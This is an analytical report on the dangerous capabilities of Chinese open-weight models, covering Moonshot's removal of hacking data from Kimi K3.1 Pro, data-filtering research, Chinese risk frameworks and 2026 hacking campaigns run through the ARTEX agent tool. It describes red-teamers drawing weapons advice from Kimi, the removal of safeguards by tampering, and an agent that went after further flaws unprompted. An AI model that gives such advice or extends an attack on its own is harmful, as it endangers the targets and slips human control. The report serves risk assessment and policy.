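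Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says it heard back only after the BBC contacted Moonshot in September. Once a model's weights are public, such a warning mainly helps the developer with its next model.

Moonshot's claim is hard to reconcile with Reflection AI's results, in which Kimi K3 refused well under half of the high-risk biology requests. The two companies may have used very different requests. A model that refuses nearly every blunt request can also still comply with a carefully written one.

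### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely. As Moonshot added more, the model also got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Mid-training is a stage of further training on selected text and code that comes before reinforcement learning. For the version it planned to publish, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It compared this version with one trained the same way but with the security data left in.

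Moonshot compared them on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. The test uses real flaws in software that includes the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs commands of its choosing in an isolated environment, and use it to retrieve a hidden string. The software's usual protections against exploits stay on. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and the model has no strict limit on time or output.

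The test is demanding, but it measures only one skill. The model doesn't have to choose a target, find the flaw unaided, move through a network or avoid detection, so a score of 81% does not mean that four in five real attacks would succeed.

Scores on Moonshot's test also can't substitute for scores on ExploitBench. In the US and UK governments' tests, K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. On Moonshot's test, where a task counts as solved only if the model gains that kind of control, K3 solved a third of the tasks. Moonshot's tasks may be easier, or the hints and generous limits may have helped.

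### How much the removal changed

The first two columns of figures below come from the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Solved | Failed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |

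The removal lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and cut the odds of success by 55%.

The effect looks much smaller when compared with the progress since K3. The new training multiplied K3's odds of success by 8.5, and would have multiplied them by 19 without the removal. The removal reduced a gain of 57 percentage points by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. So most of the new hacking ability must have come from general training, or from K3.1 Pro's better use of knowledge already present in K3.

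An attacker could also make up some of the difference by trying more often. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard and each attempt is independent. The chance p that the released model succeeds on a single attempt is then:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81, so p ≈ 43%

The same calculation gives 54% for the version without the removal. At 43% per attempt, the released model would need five attempts instead of three to exceed 90.5%. Extra attempts would help less if the model fails some tasks every time.

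The removal may have had no effect. The scores suggest a very small test, because all four match a test of 21 tasks with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but no number smaller than 21 would. If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by only two solved tasks.

If the versions were equally able and differed only on those two tasks, both differences would go against the released one a quarter of the time, as often as two coin tosses both come up tails. If the versions also differed on other tasks, in ways that cancelled out, the evidence would be weaker. With 42 tasks the chance would be at least one in 16, and with 63 at least one in 64. Training the same model twice can also produce slightly different abilities by luck.

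Removing security data plausibly reduces hacking ability, and Moonshot's figures suggest that it does, but they don't measure the reduction precisely. The improvement since K3, ten more tasks out of 21, is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What data filtering can do

The strongest evidence that data filtering works comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the joint study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

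For some of the models, the researchers first removed documents likely to teach facts useful for biological weapons. They searched the training data for a long list of technical terms. In the strictest version, they dropped every document with enough of these terms. In another, they used a small AI classifier to select which of those documents to drop, which kept more of the harmless biology documents.

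Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering's tenfold advantage over defences added after training comes from this test.

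A determined group could still afford such an attack. Its 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the original training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single modern data-centre chip can do that in a day. K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many weights, so retraining a model of its size takes much more equipment, but the extra weights may also help it relearn a subject from fewer examples. *Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but not how much harder it would be for the largest models.

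Filtering also gave much less protection when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A model with a search tool might find the same information. Combining filtering with a defence added after training helped, but the strongest attacks still succeeded.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start, so their models never learned the material. Moonshot started from K3 and filtered only the data used in later training. Anything K3 had already learned about hacking stayed in the weights, so K3.1 Pro probably does not resist retraining as the *Deep Ignorance* models did.

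Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. Information about a particular pathogen appears in a fairly small set of documents that a filter can find. Developing an exploit depends largely on understanding code, memory and debugging, which a model also learns from ordinary programming data. Removing all of that data would make the model useless for coding. Even in biology, partial filtering had little visible effect on gpt-oss.

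Antipov points out that nobody has shown how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. By Moonshot's own figures, a complete reversal would raise the score only from 81.0% to about 90.5%. Someone with enough computing power might instead exceed that level by training the model on new hacking exercises.

Moonshot does not appear to have done anything similar for biology or chemistry, the areas covered by the Beijing weapons line. Its announcement describes data removal and a before-and-after comparison only for hacking. Yet filtering has its best record in biology, and the London signatories specifically recommended it there for frontier open-weight models. K3 was among the strongest Chinese models on Reflection AI's biology tests, and K3.1 Pro, which builds on it, has presumably kept most of that knowledge.

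### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

Moonshot AI explained the removal by citing its general aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. The frontier is the best hacking ability in any model, open or closed. Moonshot AI says K3.1 Pro stays within this limit because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

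Moonshot also argues that defenders need capable open models, because access to the weights lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The company wants this ability to spread gradually, and it did not try to remove the model's skill at analysing flaws altogether. By that reasoning, cutting the test score to near zero would have been a failure, because defenders would have lost a useful tool too.

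This argument would be stronger with a separate measure of how well K3.1 Pro finds and repairs flaws. xdev-bench-hard measures only exploitation, which matters more to attackers. Defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove a flaw is serious, but they mostly need to know where the flaw is and how to fix it.

The claim to be three months behind is believable. Outside testers have put earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind in hacking. But Moonshot compared the models on its own unpublished test, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. A government institute could check the claim by running K3.1 Pro and the previous summer's closed models on the same private tasks.

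On Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, did slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro and slightly worse than the version without the removal. The removal may therefore have kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high for open-weight models on this test. If the test had 21 tasks, though, each gap is a single task.

Moonshot's principle sets the permitted level relative to rival models, so that level rises as closed models improve. The Beijing line on cyberattacks does not depend on rival models, so a model can satisfy the principle and still cross the line.

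Other developers use relative limits too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several measured their risk against that of competitors.

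These policies still cover far more than one principle in a product announcement. However, Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. Moonshot has put much less in writing, but it has published a measurement of what its safety work changed in one model.

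## Chinese research institutes' tests against their own red lines

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published almost nothing about their models' dangerous abilities. Most of the Chinese evidence on those abilities comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, which later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. Both organisations test other developers' models.

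In 2025 the two organisations drew up red and yellow lines for several kinds of danger. Shanghai AI Lab then tested 18 models, and its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking either, but the lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. These results date from July 2025, and Concordia AI has since reported a steep rise in risk.

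### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In the two organisations' Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a red line is an outcome nobody should accept. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome, so crossing it is an early warning. The current version, 2.0, from July 2026, has red lines for hacking, biological harm, chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

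Ability alone does not decide whether a model has crossed a line. Each scenario combines three elements:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and who can oversee it;
- the threat source, meaning the person or fault that could cause the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang wants a model to write attack code. If the gang has to use a hosted service that checks identities and logs requests, the scenario might stay below the yellow line. The same ability might be enough to cross the line if the gang runs the model on its own server, where nobody else sees the requests.

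The lines divide models into three zones. The table compares the general rules, as Shanghai AI Lab describes them, with the rules that Tse and colleagues added for open weights in November 2026.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if the risk stays acceptable after users alter the model |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or through a hosted service |
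| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough | Suspend release until a new evaluation |

Open weights needed a separate rule because much of the general framework depends on the developer still controlling the model. Under Framework 2.0, the developer of a yellow-zone model checks who its users are, restricts what they can send and receive, and oversees where and how they deploy it. The developer can't do these things for downloaded copies. If testers reclassify a model as red-zone after its weights are published, hosting sites and defenders have to limit the damage.

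The green-zone rule for open weights requires the developer to consider altered versions of a model as well as the published one. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to tamper with their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to give auditors full access to the weights. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models than in smaller ones, so these tests matter most for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

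For open weights, Tse and colleagues also consider a fourth element, society's resilience, which includes good cybersecurity and screening of DNA orders. A model crosses a threshold when the other three elements together outweigh what society can absorb. Developers must judge the elements together, since the framework has no separate test for each.

By that reasoning, the same model could be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals and unacceptable in one without them. But a developer cannot confine published weights to one country. A threshold based on the least prepared places an attacker could reach would be safer and much stricter.

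Tse and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get simplified tests. This would spare small developers a lot of work but, like Moonshot's release rule, it compares a model with its rivals rather than with a red line.

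Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its hosted service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, training methods or use of tools. An update such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore need new tests, even though it builds on a model that governments had already tested.

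### What Shanghai AI Lab tested in July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab chose 18 models from those available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen had public weights: six from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The five closed models were two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

The sample contained no Kimi or GLM models, and it left out OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of the strongest closed models at the time. The lab's conclusion that no model had crossed a red line therefore does not cover every model on the market in July 2025.

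The lab first measured general ability. The table gives some of its scores, in per cent.

| Model | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Multi-step tasks with tools (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 77.8 | 91.8 | 61.2 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.8 | 87.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 69.7 | 83.8 | 50.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 68.2 | 90.8 | 26.1 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 54.4 | 44.8 | 12.1 |

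Qwen3-32B was one point behind o4-mini in programming but 35 points behind on multi-step tasks. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a model can be worse at carrying out a whole attack than its programming score suggests. In UK AISI's tests a year later, GLM-5.2 was likewise further behind on a long attack than on short hacking tasks.

Five of the lab's risk tests bear on the Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattacks:

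- The first consisted of capture-the-flag challenges.
- In the autonomous attack test, the model had to analyse a flaw and write a working exploit without help.
- In the laboratory test, it had to find and correct mistakes in biological procedures.
- Two knowledge tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, measured what the model knew about hazardous material and how often it refused to share it.

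The lab rated each test on a six-step risk scale. It put both hacking tests and the laboratory test at step two. It put hazardous biological knowledge at step three, the same as persuasion, for which it placed most models in the yellow zone. The lab's concern about biology therefore came more from what models knew and were willing to say than from their skill at troubleshooting experiments.

Because the knowledge tests also cover refusals, a model that knows a lot but refuses most requests can appear as risky as one that knows little but answers everything, though the first is more worrying if the model is open-weight.

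The lab said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to make firmer claims about biology and chemistry. When Anthropic was in similar doubt over Claude Opus 4, it treated its own threshold as crossed. If the lab had done the same with the yellow line, most of the 18 models would have been in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment. Anyone could already download 13 of them.

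Shanghai AI Lab also noticed that newer models tended to score lower on hacking safety than older ones, an early sign that the green rating for hacking might not last.

Test settings can change a model's score considerably. In the lab's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% on a mathematics competition with extended reasoning and 30% without it. The lab's general results for the newer Claude Sonnet 4 cover only the version without extended reasoning. For most of the general tests, the lab used the default settings of OpenCompass, an open-source testing tool. Default settings allow a fair comparison, but they do not show the most a determined user could get from a model.

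### What changed in the February 2026 report

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* on 15 February 2026. The lab had made the hacking scenarios more complex, which helps because an easy test cannot distinguish a good model from an excellent one. It also tested ways to reduce the risks it had found.

The new edition covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It omits biology and chemistry, which were among the lab's main uncertainties in July. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 after July, so the earlier assessment of biology and chemistry is weak evidence about the Chinese models available by February.

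AI45Lab's overall programme still includes biology and chemistry, as shown on its project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The lab has also released DeepSight, a two-part set of testing tools. One part runs more than 25 collections of safety tests, and the other helps researchers diagnose the problems they find. A developer could use these tools before publishing a model's weights.

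### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Shanghai AI Lab publishes its reports occasionally, whereas Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to follow models over time. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The report covered models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

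In each area, a model gets a capability score, based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score. For misuse, the safety score measures how often the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks in tests. Concordia AI also calculates a Risk Index to compare models and track each company's models over time.

Concordia AI also looks for the models with the worst combinations of the two scores. A model is on this "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model scoring 80 for capability and 40 for safety would exclude one scoring 70 and 60, but not one scoring 90 and 85. Most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

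The highest Risk Index of any model rose over the year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology and 17% in chemistry. A single risky model can raise this maximum, so the increases do not mean that the average model became that much riskier.

DeepSeek's and Qwen's indices rose and then fell in all three areas. The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low even though these models were among the most capable, so their safeguards must have kept the indices down.

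That is a problem when people use the index to judge open weights. Suppose, for illustration, that risk equals capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards. This is not Concordia AI's formula, but it shows how a falling index can mislead.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60 | 80 |
| Requests that get past the safeguards | 50% | 10% |
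| Risk as published | 30 | 8 |
| Requests that get through after tampering | 90% | 90% |
| Risk after tampering | 54 | 72 |

The newer model looks much safer than the older one as published, but it is more dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. The later fall in DeepSeek's and Qwen's indices could therefore be good for people who use the models as published, yet provide no protection against someone who alters them. The capability score matters more for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

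Capability scores rose quickly in hacking. The table gives the best score by any model on three tests.

| Test | Skill | A year earlier | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag puzzles | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Concordia AI compared models with human experts in biology. Four models, including o4-mini, did better than the experts on BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find problems in laboratory procedures. Two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than the experts at planning gene-cloning experiments. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5, below the experts' 79. Scores for weapons-relevant chemistry knowledge had risen only slightly and differed little between models.

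Refusal rates depended heavily on the questions. On SciKnowEval's harmful biology requests, 40% of the models refused more than four in five. Only 15% refused that many on SOSBench-Bio, another set of harmful biology requests, and 30% did in chemistry. A company that tested its model on the easier set could truthfully report a high refusal rate even if the model often answered other dangerous questions.

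Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The most capable models were still mostly closed.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, it reported there that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of the platform had launched on 19 July, so a change in method may account for part of the increase. If it does not, dangerous abilities were growing faster than safeguards were improving.

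Concordia AI's work with Z.ai gives it a better view of how a developer operates but is also a reason to check its ratings against those of testers with no ties to Chinese companies.

### Where Chinese and foreign results differ

The table compares the Chinese findings with foreign ones on the same model or the same kind of danger.

| Subject | Chinese finding | Foreign finding | Main reason for any difference |
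|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, mid-2025 models | Shanghai AI Lab: could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | Anthropic: R1-0528 created no materially new national security risk | Threshold |
| Hacking, R1-0528 | Shanghai AI Lab: below the yellow line | CAISI: well behind the best American models | No conflict |
| Cybench, late 2025 | Concordia AI: best score 40% | CAISI: GPT-5 scored 73.5% | Probably the test set-up |
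| Jailbreaks, 2025 | Concordia AI: only GPT and Claude models were consistently strong | CAISI: R1-0528 complied far more often than American models | No conflict |
| Hacking, newest models | Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025: no model over the yellow line | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026: Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack | Date |

Shanghai AI Lab and Anthropic disagree over biology mostly because they used different thresholds. The lab's yellow line is an early warning, and the lab said only that it could not rule out that models had reached it. Anthropic asked whether R1-0528 already created a new danger to national security. Both conclusions can be right, because a model can justify a warning before it makes a real attack more likely.

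Concordia AI tested GPT-5 on DNA and protein questions. If it also ran the model on Cybench, the model solved at most 40% of the puzzles, compared with 73.5% in CAISI's test. Thresholds cannot explain the difference, because both testers reported the share of puzzles solved, but they may have given the model different tools, numbers of attempts or selections of puzzles. CAISI's result shows that the model could do much more than Concordia AI's best score suggests.

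A test set-up that holds back the strongest models makes them score closer to average ones. This could be one reason Concordia AI found open and closed models broadly equal while CAISI and UK AISI found the best Chinese models months behind. Another possible reason is that Concordia AI compared large groups of models, whereas the two government institutes compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones. Two groups can perform similarly on average even if one contains all the strongest models.

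Moonshot released Kimi K3 a year after Shanghai AI Lab's first tests, so K3's success at hacking does not show that the lab was wrong about earlier models. But the lab's green rating for hacking is not evidence about K3 or GLM-5.3.

Test results also depend on how much work the tester lets the model do. Forkast reports that K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, in the attempt that succeeded. A tester who set a much lower limit might have stopped the same attack partway through and recorded a failure. Even a test with the higher limit may understate the danger from an attacker who can run the model for weeks.

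Chinese and American findings on safeguards are broadly consistent. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving, and two months later CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

Few Chinese testers besides Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI look for these dangers. *AI Safety in China #24* reports on a comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests by CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. A model could pass many Chinese safety tests without anyone having checked whether it can break into a network or help someone design a pathogen.

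## Evidence from misuse of released models

Attackers used Chinese open-weight models in several hacking campaigns in 2026, most often DeepSeek's. There appears to be no public case of anyone using one to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Such use could go unnoticed, however, because planning a weapon may leave no traces that anyone else can see, whereas hacking leaves them on the victim's computers.

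Real cases also lack the comparison group that an uplift trial has. They can show that an attacker used a model and what damage followed, but not what the same attacker would have managed without it.

### Hacking campaigns that used Chinese models

One of the most detailed accounts is *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). It describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into a single attacker in Zhuhai, China. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks with software tools. When the first attack failed, the agent searched for other known flaws without being told to and picked out the most promising.

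The agent then tried to exploit three flaws by itself and failed each time, because the targets required a login or had a risky setting turned off. The attacker did steal some data and run commands on a target, but by hand and through other flaws. Unit 42 found that the campaign had limited impact and fully compromised none of its targets, yet concluded that the attacker had a working end-to-end autonomous attack system. The results support only the narrower conclusion that the model could choose and attempt attacks by itself.

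The larger campaigns used ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several AI agents to break into networks. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, dates malicious use of the program to August or earlier. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

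In late September and early October, an attacker used ARTEX to break into several South Korean financial institutions and took personal data on about 67,000 people. The American security company CrowdStrike reports in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it found infrastructure linked to the campaign. CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in Guangdong but cannot confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026).

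Press accounts differ on which models the attacker used. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 among its keywords. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, refers simply to Claude. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its use does not prove that the attacker used a Claude model.

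Vapor Panda, a hacking group that CrowdStrike links to China, began a bigger campaign on 17 October. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second, commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of them.

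A human operator supervised the agents and intervened to steer them. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the reported limit for the test attack that Kimi K3 completed. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because an agent's token count rises each time it rereads its notes. But real attackers evidently let models work for much longer than some testers do.

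CrowdStrike knows about DeepSeek's role because investigators recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the attackers' controller, which the attackers sometimes left exposed on the internet. The transcripts are strong evidence that the group used DeepSeek, but they do not establish how much the other model contributed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

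In other attacks, it is unclear which model the attackers chose:

- **ConnectWise.** The China-linked group Storm-0940 used ARTEX against customers of this software company. It targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some, according to Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*. One version of the FBI's alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins", which may have failed, so 2,250 is not a safe count of victims.
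- **A healthcare organisation in Argentina.** The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, with very basic instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, according to a CrowdStrike analyst whom Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes.

The table sets out how well the public evidence ties each attack to a Chinese model.

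| Attack | Models linked to it | Known harm | Evidence that a Chinese model took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai attacker | DeepSeek; Qwen, GLM and Kimi set up; Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried | Some data stolen, no full compromise | Strong: Unit 42 observed an agent session |
| South Korean finance | DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Claude or Claude Code | Data on about 67,000 people stolen | Moderate: accounts differ on the models |
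| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Intrusions at nine organisations | Strong, but DeepSeek's share of the work is unknown |
| ConnectWise | Unclear | Privileged access at some organisations | Weak |
| Argentine healthcare | Unclear | One organisation breached | Weak |

In December the FBI said ARTEX showed a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026), but people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks (ThreatRoundup, 2026). None of these cases therefore clearly shows a Chinese model crossing the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which requires a model to carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. The South Korean breaches come closest to meeting the damage requirement, but the FBI's alert does not estimate their cost. The Argentine attack comes closest to being autonomous, but the model behind it might not have been Chinese.

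### What the British and American agencies report

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were using automated hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

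The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. They are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although future programs may be less noisy.

Neither Martin nor Johnson quantifies the rise, and it is hard to reconcile with what officials were seeing only weeks earlier. On 22 September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

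Victims may have taken weeks to discover and report the attacks. Attackers may have switched from older methods to AI, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without changing the total much. Noisy, widely shared tools such as ARTEX may also have made the use of AI easier to recognise.

The NCSC's explanation for the rise covers both open models and illicitly resold ones, but does not separate their contributions. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. These are smaller, cheaper relatives of models such as V4 Pro. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the work looks like security testing.

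This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the task had no stated malicious purpose. It also suggests attackers do not need the most capable model. If a cheap model is good enough to attack poorly defended targets, a rule that covers only the strongest open-weight models would miss much of the misuse seen so far.

ARTEX's history suggests that anything released openly is hard to recall. Its developer removed the code from the hosting site GitHub on 8 October, but other people had copied it, and the program evidently kept spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

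### Whether the attackers needed open weights

An attack can use DeepSeek without depending on the release of the model's weights. An attacker can download the model, rent it from a company that hosts it, or pay DeepSeek for its online service. The FBI says ARTEX connects to outside model providers, which suggests that many attackers used a hosted copy.

The difference affects what each case shows about open release. If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have logged their requests and closed their accounts, and keeping the weights secret would not by itself have stopped them. If they used another host, the host could have intervened, but it could offer the model only because DeepSeek had published the weights. Only if they ran a private copy would no company have been able to monitor or block them. It is unclear from public accounts which route Vapor Panda or the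 South Korean attacker took.

Attackers also use closed models. Vapor Panda paired DeepSeek with a commercial model, and ARTEX can connect to Claude and GPT. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) summarises an Amazon investigation into groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then used those credentials to run the AI that searched for more. The developer of a closed model may at first mistake such an attacker for a paying customer.

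This makes the marginal risk of any one open-weight release hard to judge from these cases. The Zhuhai attacker had set up four other families of Chinese models and could presumably have switched to one of them if DeepSeek's had been unavailable. Vapor Panda was already active in 2021, before any of these models existed. CrowdStrike believes that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, without changing the group's basic mission. That added capacity came from the program and two models together, and nobody can say how much of it DeepSeek supplied.

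### Biology and chemistry

Mindgard's testers got advice on biological weapons from Kimi models while looking for weaknesses to report. The result is evidence about the models' safeguards, not a case of someone trying to make a weapon.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had disrupted biological misuse of its models. It could see the misuse because it hosts the models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies could look for misuse in the same way on the models they host, but not in copies that people run privately.

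A developer that searches for misuse and publishes what it finds adds to the public cases involving its own model. Counting those cases would therefore make Claude look more dangerous than Kimi, even if people misused both equally often. Anthropic's report is also relevant to open-weight models because a user the company bans could download one and continue, and no company would see the second attempt.

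The lack of cases also has more reassuring explanations. Few people want to make such weapons, and most who do would struggle with the laboratory work, for which Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI. Quite possibly, nobody has seriously tried to make one with a Chinese open-weight model.

### How much the absence of cases shows

The value of finding no cases depends on how likely an attempt is to come to light. Suppose, for illustration, that six people a year use a model for serious work on a biological weapon. With a closed model, the developer has a 50% chance of noticing each one. With a privately run open-weight model, an attempt becomes known only if the police seize a computer or an acquaintance reports the person, and the chance is 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all six go unnoticed is:

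- Closed model: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%
- Open-weight model: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

A year without a known case would be strong evidence that there had not been six attempts with the closed model, but almost no evidence of this for the open-weight model. Hearing of no cases would be equally unlikely, at about 1.6% (0.95⁸¹), only if there had been about 81 attempts with the open-weight model.

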